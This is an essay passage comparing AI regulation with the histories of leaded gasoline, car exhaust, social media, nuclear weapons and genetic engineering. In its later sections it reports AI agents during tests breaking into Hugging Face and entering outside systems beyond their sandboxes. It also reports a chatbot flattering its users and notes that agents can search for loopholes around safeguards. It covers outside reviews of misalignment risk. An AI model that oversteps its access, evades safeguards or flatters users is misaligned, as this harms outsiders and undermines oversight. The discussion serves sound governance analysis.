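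Pool found that the better forecasters understood both the equipment and the market for it. In 1878, when most telephones connected only two places, Alexander Graham Bell described central offices that would link homes, shops and factories. The same year, William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, said Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. Preece knew the technology, but he judged demand by how people already sent messages.

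Bell's success is also less impressive as prediction because he and his business partners could build the network they had forecast. This limits what we can learn about side effects from the telephone. Developers were good at predicting how their own product would grow, but predicting whom it will hurt is a different skill, and they have less reason to make those predictions publicly.

Sensible forecasts also failed. Many people in the late nineteenth century expected the telephone to become a broadcasting service. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that read out news and stock prices during the day and carried concerts in the evening. More than 6,000 people eventually subscribed. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, radio put an end to the idea. Nobody could have predicted this by looking only at telephones.

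Even in hindsight, it can be difficult to tell whose predictions were right. Pool wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". People worried that the telephone would destroy privacy, and operators and neighbours on shared lines did listen in. But callers could also discuss private matters without putting them in writing, and a call often replaced an unexpected visit.

### Checking the record more widely

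Pool's book belonged to a larger American effort. In the late 1960s Congress began looking for early warning of the effects of new technologies, and in 1972 it set up the Office of Technology Assessment. The office produced about 750 reports and other publications over more than two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In a 1976 definition quoted by IAIA, Joseph Coates wrote that technology assessment emphasises consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". Vary Coates counts 43 assessments that the National Science Foundation funded between 1971 and 1977, along with 23 related studies.

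Some researchers applied the method to old technologies. In a retrospective assessment, they find the main decision points and ask what effects followed and what a careful study at the time might have revealed. *A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) covers the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. *Water and Wastes* (Tarr, McCurley and colleagues, 1984) covers American sewage between 1800 and 1932, including the values that shaped each choice.

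The sewage case looks a lot like the later history of cars. Cities chose to purify their drinking water rather than treat their sewage before releasing it into rivers. Tarr and McMichael (1977) conclude that decisions like this led to unanticipated results, which required new technologies and more government regulation. The harm was also an externality, because a city that releases raw sewage saves money at the expense of the towns downstream.

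Histories of this kind explain particular decisions well, but the researchers know the outcome, which makes the important decision look more obvious than it was. They also don't give a success rate for forecasts, which requires scoring a large number of them, good and bad.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about technology with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

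The historian Jill Lepore found that most of the machines predicted in a set of forecasts from 1968 now exist, but that most have had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated", as The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) reports. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that sending pictures and text would become almost as universal as the telephone, but added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

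Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed 100 likely innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. But these were forecasts of what machines would do, and someone could have predicted the price of computing in 2010 exactly without foreseeing infinite scroll.

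Fye (2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and accuracy was higher over short horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

Famous futurists have a poor record. Luu scored the predictions of several of them and put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3 percent. John Naisbitt, who worked from trends in newspapers, seemed to do better on the big picture, but his predictions were too vague to score. Ranking forecasters by hit rate can therefore mislead, because a vague prediction never counts as a miss.

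This evidence gives some support to Cuéllar and colleagues, who argue that side effects are hard to predict and that experts from other fields do no better than technologists. It is weaker support for ignoring warnings, because the studies average over every kind of forecast, including guesses about society half a century ahead. Clark's letter about lead was a much easier kind of prediction, since it concerned a known poison in a product about to go on sale, and a low average across all forecasts is no reason to dismiss a warning like that.

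### Panics about radio, comics and television

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), by one of the psychologists behind the Bradford social media trial, collects alarms that seem to have come to little. It begins with a 1941 study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 by Mary Preston, an American paediatrician. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and wrote that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Americans owned 44 million radios in 1940, up from 1.5 million in 1923. Today many parents would be very pleased if their children listened to radio plays.

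In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring in restrictions on their content, but teenagers continued to be aggressive. The researcher Carol Tilley later found from Wertham's papers that he had exaggerated and altered some of his evidence. After the concern over comics, an American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

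Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology spreads quickly, and people connect it with whatever already worries them about the young.
2. Politicians gain attention by taking up the worry, and ask scientists to find the answer.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have little theory that carries over from the last technology. They ask first whether it harms all children and only later which children, what content and in what circumstances.
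4. Before they have useful answers, something newer comes along and the worry moves to that.

The panics are strikingly similar, which should make anyone cautious about claiming that this time is different. But people can stop worrying about a harm even though it remains. Americans grew used to traffic deaths in the 1920s while the number of deaths rose, and Robert Kehoe made a similar mistake about lead in the blood. Parents now find the fear of radio funny, but that is fairly weak evidence that radio did no harm. Orben objects to the cycle of panics because it wastes effort and delays policies that might help, and she does not argue that new technologies are harmless.

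Her examples are useful here mainly because they correct for selection bias. Cars, the open internet and social media became precedents because they went badly, and someone who studies only such cases will find in almost every one a critic who was right but ignored.

Suppose that 10 out of every 100 new technologies do serious harm, and that critics warn about 9 of those 10 but also about 60 of the 90 harmless ones. A historian who looks only at the harmful technologies will find that critics warned about 90 percent of them. But only 9 of the critics' 69 warnings, or 13 percent, were correct. A regulator deciding how to respond to the next warning would need the lower figure.

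Sorting the warnings by quality helps. Suppose that only 13 of the 69 warnings identified a mechanism and came with evidence, and that 7 of those 13 were about technologies that proved harmful. Warnings of that quality would be right 54 percent of the time, which would justify at least an independent test. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the gap between 90 and 13 percent shows how misleading it can be to look only at disasters.

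A collection of panics has the opposite bias, and both kinds of collection leave out the harms that people dealt with promptly. Few people remember the solvent that poisoned British aircraft workers until chemists replaced it in 1917, because there was nothing left to argue about.

### Whether "unintended" excuses too much

Some critics think the vocabulary of "unintended consequences" itself protects companies. In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) tell a story based on several of their own conversations. A feminist scholar meets a colleague who admires a plan to control a city's traffic from one centre so that ambulances can get through faster. She brings up mass surveillance, hacking, the sensors' environmental impact and the long wait patients face at the hospital. He replies, "Sure. There are always unintended consequences," and the conversation moves on.

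Parvin and Pollock argue that people now use the phrase "unintended consequences" for effects that they could anticipate but that fall outside the product builder's job. Calling an effect unintended lets a builder agree with a critic without changing anything. They call this the "angel trick", because an angel only carries out God's orders within a small area, and a builder who claims the same modest role can leave everything else to ethicists and officials. They also note that builders are quick to take credit when a side effect turns out well.

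They borrow another point from the political scientist Frank de Zwart, that academics like the phrase too because it lets them assume officials were ignorant. Academics can then publish a paper revealing the supposedly overlooked effect without addressing the harder question of why officials who knew about it went ahead.

The criticism fits several of the older cases. Companies that automatically paid websites by the click, for instance, treated the truth of what those sites published as someone else's responsibility. But intention does matter. Courts generally punish deliberate harm more severely than carelessness, and nobody at General Motors wanted to make children less intelligent. Parvin and Pollock also make foresight sound too easy when they call such effects "perfectly foreseeable". The scholar in their story lists at least four problems at once. Given how badly people have predicted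 the effects of technology, a designer could reasonably ask which of those problems are likely and how serious they would be.

Parvin and Pollock concede that the phrase has a use, since it lets critics expose a harm without first proving who was to blame. An engineer may well talk more freely about a mistake if the discussion doesn't begin with an accusation.

These replies work when "unintended" describes a motive, but not when people offer it as an explanation, because the word doesn't show whether anyone expected the harm. Writers can avoid most of this problem by saying who anticipated an effect and who didn't. Nobody at Ford intended smog in 1940 or in 1955, but by 1955 Ford had a letter from Kenneth Hahn asking about it.

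### Knowledge or power

The dates can be used to test both claims in Collingridge's dilemma, that knowledge of a technology's harms comes too late and that by then change is expensive and slow.

The history of lead contradicts the first claim. When Clark wrote his letter, stopping leaded fuel would have been about as easy as it would ever be, and he knew enough to justify an independent test, but the surgeon general had no power to require one. Crashes and false information online don't fit the claim either, because people recognised both early. Smog fits it well, and so does carbon dioxide until about 1965.

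Collingridge was right that control comes slowly, but less reliable about how expensive it is. The first smog control on cars was a cheap tube, the rule on leaded gasoline closed far fewer refineries than the industry had feared, and Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions by changing a number in its ranking formula. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions from cars does fit his claim about expense, since it involves the engine, the fuel and where people have chosen to live.

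On a fair reading, Collingridge's idea of entrenchment covers powerful interests as well as machinery. The Cincinnati vote of 1923 supports this, and a company that makes its money from users' attention is entrenched in a similar way. But if the obstacle is that powerful groups benefit from the technology as it is, better forecasts alone will not remove it.

Orben uses Collingridge to argue that governments can't wait for conclusive evidence. Her example is Britain's attempt to keep children from online pornography by checking ages. She writes that the checks, coming so late in the internet's history, would have required databases of extremely sensitive personal information. Officials are also unlikely to use the powers they have if they believe technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop, and 53 percent of policymakers agreed with that view in a 1990s survey she cites.

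Knowledge and power are also harder to separate than the dilemma suggests, because those with power over a product often decide who gets to study it. General Motors and Ethyl gained a say over the government's research into lead, and Meta stopped Project Mercury after an unwelcome result. In both cases, the companies' influence over research, rather than the difficulty of the science, kept the public from knowing more. In Myanmar, by contrast, Facebook received a specific warning early enough to act, but the people at risk could not make the company do so.

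Los Angeles comes closest to a controlled test. Haagen-Smit's 1952 explanation of smog implicated both the oil industry and the car, so officials had the same knowledge about each. The county's pollution agency had authority over local refineries and storage tanks, and a rule on tanks followed in 1953. It had no authority over what carmakers sold, and the state did not force them to control exhaust until 1964. Part of the difference is that sealing a tank is easier than cleaning up an engine, but that doesn't explain the long wait for the crankcase tube, which was also simple.

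## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks down

Less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, American senators were citing social media as a reason to regulate AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on 16 May 2023 by saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before its risks became real. *To Move Forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) reports Sam Altman's testimony that many familiar problems would be "on steroids" with AI.

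### Who uses the precedents

Most people who cite social media as a precedent want governments to act earlier on AI. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders list five features of social media that they think harmed society and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. The one big difference they see is that "this time, we know it's all coming". In November 2026 Belli argued that outsiders should audit chatbots, that lawmakers should pass privacy laws before companies settle on a business model, and that a company's incentives shape what its users experience. He pointed out that the main AI safety laws in the European Union and California still rely mostly on companies to test themselves.

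Politicians seem to have accepted the argument about timing. *Politicians couldn't keep kids off social media. They'll try again with AI* (Smith, 2026) describes leaders of both American parties confronting AI before it becomes as common as short videos.

The position paper *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024; ICML 2025) compares 21 features of generative AI and social media and finds that they share 12. Both record what users do and adapt to them, and neither shows how its algorithms reach decisions. Chatbots differ from social media in that they talk to one person at a time, usually wait for a request and serve many purposes. Appel considers most of these differences a matter of degree, so she expects lessons from social media about transparency, researchers' access and young people's well-being to apply to generative AI.

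Paić and Serkin (2025) compare AI with cars in *The impact of artificial intelligence*. They note that in 2019 traffic killed about 27 of every 100,000 people in Africa and 7 in Europe. They credit stronger regulation for the lower rates and conclude that AI needs it too. But Europe also has newer cars and faster ambulances, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation. It does show that cars can do very different amounts of harm in different places.

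### The opposite lesson from the same history

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects the comparison with social media. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* argues that people still can't agree what better social media would look like. Some want platforms to remove more posts and others want fewer removed. Even where most people share a goal, such as privacy, Congress has failed to agree on a law. Rules have side effects too. For example, a law against online sex trafficking may have put sex workers in danger.

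This argument is convincing about what people may post, where Democrats and Republicans have wanted opposite changes for years. It is less convincing about design, because few people would have defended Facebook's 2018 ranking formula if they had known about it at the time.

ITIF's argument is stronger when it warns against copying rules that have not yet worked. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states and objects that many borrow age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media policy. The first results of Australia's social media ban for under-16s give her some support, since the ban reduced accounts much more than use.

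*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and describes a historical pattern of "wonder, then fear, then legislation", in which new laws protect established companies and suppress experiments. The article recommends the common law, the general rules that judges built up through cases. Britain's red flag law fits the pattern fairly well. AEI, another Washington think tank, adds that Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later. Regulators could limit the new vehicles to a walking pace, but they could not override the existing rights of horse-drawn carriages to use the road.

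The common law was much less effective against pollution. No lawsuit stopped leaded gasoline in the half century before Congress gave an agency the power to regulate it.

A broader optimism about AI rests on how earlier technologies turned out. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* acknowledges that motor transport brought pollution, traffic and accidents but judges the overall balance "overwhelmingly positive". It expects people to manage AI's risks the same way, by gradually improving rules and practices. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* draws on similar history but puts more weight on the rules, calling the policy response a crucial variable in reducing harm. The two positions are compatible, since cars became safer and cleaner partly because governments required seat belts and catalytic converters.

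Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They want societies to become better at absorbing shocks, whatever the cause. They also warn that drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

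### A test for a good analogy

People on both sides tend to compare whole technologies, which makes it easy to pick whichever resemblance suits them. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) object to such comparisons in *AI is (not) the new*. Someone who calls AI a new printing press might mean that it copies text cheaply, weakens existing authorities or changes culture quickly, and each meaning suggests a different policy. Qadri and colleagues instead ask what activity the technology affects, what principle it works on there, and what technical means it uses.

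They also separate consequences that follow from a technology's mechanism from those that depend on people's choices. A printing press necessarily produces identical copies, but splitting the Catholic Church also took translators and friendly princes. Similarly, any gasoline engine releases carbon dioxide, but General Motors chose to add lead to the fuel.

For harms, this suggests a simple test. A precedent is a good guide to AI only if the two share the mechanism that produced the harm. Applied to chatbots, the test gives mixed results:

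| Earlier harm | What produced it | Do chatbots share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds that promoted anger | Software aimed for reactions that were easy to count | Yes, if developers train on users' ratings |
| Hours lost to endless feeds | New material arrived without a request | Mostly no, because a chatbot usually waits for a question |
| People who felt unable to leave | Their friends stayed | Weakly, although a chatbot that remembers its user is harder to give up |
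| False stories that spread widely | Users passed posts to other users | Only when people post AI-written material elsewhere |
| Lead poisoning | The seller influenced the safety research, and outsiders bore the cost | Companies do much of their own testing, and outsiders bear some of the cost |

Counting shared features, as Appel does, can therefore mislead. Endless content and connections between users are only two of the nine features on which generative AI and social media differ, but they account for much of the damage social media did. But one shared mechanism, training on approval, is enough to make the history of engagement ranking relevant to sycophancy.

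The test also shows that a chatbot is less like a search engine than it seems. A search engine points to a page with an address and usually an author, whereas a language model blends patterns from many texts into one answer. Claims from a scientific journal and a chat forum can therefore appear in the same style. Qadri and colleagues argue that adding citations only partly solves this, because people still read the model's version instead of the source.

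If AI shares a mechanism with an earlier technology, that is a reason to expect the same kind of harm, but not the same amount. People can also disagree about which features are part of the mechanism. For example, Qadri and colleagues concede that nobody has settled whether language models are hard to inspect by nature or because developers have invested too little in inspecting them.

### Makers who warn about their own product

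In 1953 Ford denied that exhaust vapours were an air pollution problem. Seventy years later, Altman told the Senate that his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Vermeer makes a similar contrast with the internet, whose early developers worried about privacy but little about human safety, whereas people have imagined AI endangering humans since the field began.

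The warnings have since become more common. By September 2026, AI researchers had resigned over safety concerns and some prominent leaders in the field were asking for stronger government oversight, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). If AI causes a disaster of the kind these people describe, nobody will be able to call it unanticipated, because at the least, people will have overruled warnings about it.

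Some people doubt AI companies' motives for warning about AI. Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, as saying of the leading labs' warnings, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is." A warning is most credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, but telling investors that a product could change the world, even for the worse, may attract money, and strict licensing could keep out smaller rivals. A self-interested warning can still be correct, so it makes sense to judge it by the mechanism it identifies and the evidence for that mechanism.

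A more serious limit is that the makers forecast only some harms. OpenAI warned about propagandists in 2019 but did not foresee the trouble its chatbot's flattery of users would cause in 2025. A company that speaks frankly about catastrophe may still not have looked for ordinary harms.

The warnings have not necessarily led to restraint either. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses repeatedly presented AI's development as unstoppable, and senators adopted the idea. Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen because companies were in a "gold rush", although he also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach argues that the belief that AI's development was inevitable helped to rule out slowing it down.

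Because AI companies are candid about the risks, early ignorance is a weaker excuse for inaction than it was in the older cases. But warnings can still go unheeded. William Mansfield Clark's letter about lead failed because nobody who read it had both the power and the will to act on it, and candour does not solve that problem if each company still expects its rivals to press ahead.

### Whether AI changes too fast

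In the four older cases that produced an effective rule, the rule came an average of 22 years after the evidence was solid. Even if AI companies replaced their main models only once a year, regulators working at that pace would be 22 generations behind. Researchers also struggle to keep up, because a company may have withdrawn the model being studied by the time a team has recruited volunteers, followed them for months and published the results.

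Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this confuses the speed of invention with the speed of its effects. Someone has to turn a new method into a useful product, then people have to try it, and then organisations have to change how they work. When factories electrified, for example, owners had to reorganise before they gained much. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites figures showing that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Those numbers are now out of date, but they show how much a count of users can overstate the change in working life.

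Some scholars have continued to accept the argument as the technology has improved. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) wrote in November that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The same month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accepted that AI is transformative but still expected human and organisational change to set the pace.

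AI will probably raise productivity slowly, because the economic benefits depend on firms rearranging their work. Some harms don't depend on this, so they can spread very fast in the meantime. In 2025, an OpenAI update that made its chatbot flatter users reached a vast number of existing users within days.

But a company can often withdraw software as quickly as it releases it. OpenAI undid that update in about a day, while unsafe cars stay on the road for years. The slow part of fixing an online chatbot is therefore noticing the harm and deciding to act.

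In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single milestone in a lab would put everyone out of work. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that slow early effects are little evidence that a technology is continuous with earlier ones.

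### One technology with many uses

Facebook is mainly for communicating, but a language model can write software, mark essays, discuss a medical symptom and keep a lonely person company. No single precedent covers all these uses, and a law written for "AI" in general risks being too strict for one use and too lax for another. Brookings and *Law Proofing the Future* disagree about how much new law AI needs, but both argue for dealing with particular effects rather than fears about the technology as a whole.

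But the car also had several uses and caused several harms. Governments dealt with these harms through different agencies and rules, without needing a general theory of the car. Qadri and colleagues make the same point about the telegraph, which shortened news reports and also reorganised commodity trading. AI's many uses are a reason to choose a separate precedent for each one.

Some harms start inside the model, before anyone decides how to use it. A model that flatters its users may do so whether they ask about code, an illness or a quarrel. Lead in fuel was a similar problem, because refineries added it and delivery vans, taxis and family cars all emitted it. Regulating each kind of vehicle separately would have been a poor way to remove it.

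### Machines that act by themselves

In every older case, the damage resulted from something a person did, such as driving or sharing a post. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, can cause damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet.

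*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that policies based on comparing AI with tools fail because AI systems shape events in ways that no one can fully predict or trace to a single person. It concludes that law should treat these systems as actors in society.

Narayanan and Kapoor insist that AI is a tool that people can and should control. The incidents are consistent with this view, because people chose the tasks, built the test environments and made the mistakes that let the models get out of them. Calling the models independent actors could even help the companies by making an engineering failure look like someone else's decision. Social media is also a partial precedent, since software selected which posts went to the top of each feed.

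None of the precedents involved a machine that could find its own way around a safeguard. Cincinnati's speed governors had a loophole, coasting downhill in neutral, but a person had to find it and want to use it. An AI agent pursuing a goal can search for loopholes itself, thousands of times. A safety rule for AI therefore has to withstand attempts to get around it by the AI as well as by its users.

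The incidents also count against one part of the normal technology view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but Hugging Face suffered a real break-in during a test. If development can harm outsiders, monitoring that begins after release starts too late. The distinction between development and deployment was much safer to rely on for cars, because a prototype on a test track endangered hardly anyone outside the track.

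### A handful of companies

Only a few companies build the strongest AI models, partly because doing so takes enormous computing power. That should make them easier to supervise than the millions of people who run websites. Focusing on a few companies worked for car exhaust, where Congress had to change the behaviour of manufacturers and left more than a hundred million drivers mostly alone.

Rules are easier to enforce when an industry has few companies, but they can be harder to pass. Leaded gasoline was the most concentrated case. An order to one firm, Ethyl, could have stopped it in 1925, yet no effective rule came for decades. The carmakers were few enough to coordinate, and the Justice Department accused them of doing so to delay pollution controls. Schneier and Sanders expect a similar problem in AI, with dominant firms using their wealth to block laws that would limit their power.

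A model is also harder to control once it leaves the company that built it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex facilities. Encryption software was similarly hard to control. According to Vermeer's history, American export restrictions probably limited its spread, but people who badly wanted strong encryption still got it, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted for decades.

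### Harm that is sudden or permanent

Most of the older harms grew slowly enough for people to react. Even the permanent losses, such as lower IQ, built up year by year, so reacting late allowed a great deal of harm but still prevented some.

We can learn little from that experience about a harm that arrives all at once, such as an engineered epidemic, or one that people can't reverse, such as losing control of a system that resists correction. If the first such event is large enough, a government cannot learn from it and do better the next time. For such harms, Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that are quick to discover and easy to undo is a reason to avoid certain experiments altogether.

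The fact that earlier technologies turned out well is also weaker evidence than it seems that AI will too. ITIF counts about half a dozen major general-purpose technologies in modern times. Suppose each had carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The chance that all six would turn out well is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. Six successes would therefore be unsurprising even if the risk had been alarmingly high. The record is biased as well, because if a technology had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to record it.

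This argument removes a reason for confidence but gives no reason for alarm. The six cases would have been at least as likely to turn out well if the risk had been close to zero. Vermeer observed in 2024 that descriptions of an AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of scenarios for nuclear war. Estimating the likelihood of such a catastrophe requires evidence about AI systems themselves, which the history of cars and social media feeds can't provide.

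### Nuclear and biological precedents

Writers who worry most about catastrophe often prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make this comparison and found that it often rests on the scale of the possible harm. The nuclear record is also encouraging. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but by Vermeer's count only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

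Nuclear weapons are a poor match for AI when judged by whether they cause harm through the same mechanism. A bomb does harm when a state decides to use it, and building one takes scarce material that inspectors can track. Private companies lead AI development, their product is software that anyone can copy, and most of its uses are peaceful. Some researchers want governments to track advanced computer chips much as inspectors track uranium. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to publishing a finished model for anyone to download.

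Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful where the two cases differ. It provides terms for discussing rivalry between powerful states, and it includes failures worth studying. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A treaty that froze one country's advantage in AI would probably meet the same objection. The plan also shows that governments have seriously discussed handing a powerful technology to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI would have a precedent.

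Genetic engineering may be a closer precedent for AI, because the knowledge spreads easily and an altered organism can copy itself. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species and worried that they might create a microbe that caused cancer. They voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under specific restrictions.

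The biologists had an advantage that AI developers lack, because the biotechnology industry barely existed and nobody lost a market by waiting a few months. The agreement among scientists also weakened over time. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had broken his country's rules by editing them, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists had known of the work and had not stopped it.

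Vermeer proposes matching the precedent to the kind of AI. Rules like those for nuclear technology might suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on trackable equipment. Genetic engineering is the better guide to systems that are dangerous but easy to obtain, and the internet to those that pose little risk. This is sensible, but a general-purpose model does not stay in one group. The same model might help one user with homework and another with a pathogen, and a model that was expensive to build could become easy to obtain on the day someone publishes its weights.

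## Rules that worked for older technologies and their use for AI

Governments, courts and researchers have tried five main ways to deal with harms from cars, fuel and social media, and people now propose all five for AI: proof of safety before sale, research that the maker doesn't control, liability, measurable standards, and measures that catch problems during or after release.

### Proof of safety before sale

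Companies did not have to show that leaded gasoline was safe before selling it, and American regulators took half a century to gain the power to restrict it without first proving harm.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 partly reverses that burden of proof. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a company must assess the risks, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. The company usually does the assessment itself.

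Companies were originally due to comply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. One reason was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. It would be unfair to make companies prove they meet unfinished standards, but the systems stay on sale in the meantime. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers of the most capable models must test them for severe risks.

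The United States has no comparable federal law. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause but proposes five elements for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
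- Government agencies or licensed testers would check each model for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.
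- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

This would place the burden of proof between the positions of the two sides at the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline. A company would have to submit its model for testing, but the government could stop the company only after finding an unacceptable risk. The power over training and internal use matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

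Critics object that a market leader is proposing rules for its own market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The objection has an economic basis. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $50 million per model. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $50 million would spend all of it. Limiting the rules to frontier models would spare most small firms, but a rival would still face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders. A limit on the pace of progress could also keep the current leaders ahead.

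None of this makes the proposals wrong, and they would bind Anthropic too. A bill is better judged by its wording than by its supporters' motives. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the bill also made it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Motoring interests similarly helped write the 1925 Los Angeles traffic code, which put most of the new duties on pedestrians.

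Any such law also faces political obstacles. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto anything they pass. Another academic thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### Research the maker does not control

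General Motors and its partners gained the right to approve the government's first study of leaded gasoline. After an unwelcome result, Meta cancelled its own research on leaving Facebook.

AI companies now let some outsiders check their work. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment low, having called it very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluator METR agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher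 risk.

In 1926, a committee found no grounds for banning leaded gasoline but warned that wider use might change that conclusion. The government left it to industry to repeat the assessment. A finding that an AI model is safe mostly because it is weak has a similar limit. It holds only until the next model, so somebody has to repeat the assessment.

The terms of the October review were poor. METR's staff worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it did neither. A newer arrangement gives outsiders more freedom. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides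 what falls within those categories. By contrast, the terms of the Bureau of Mines study became more restrictive over time.

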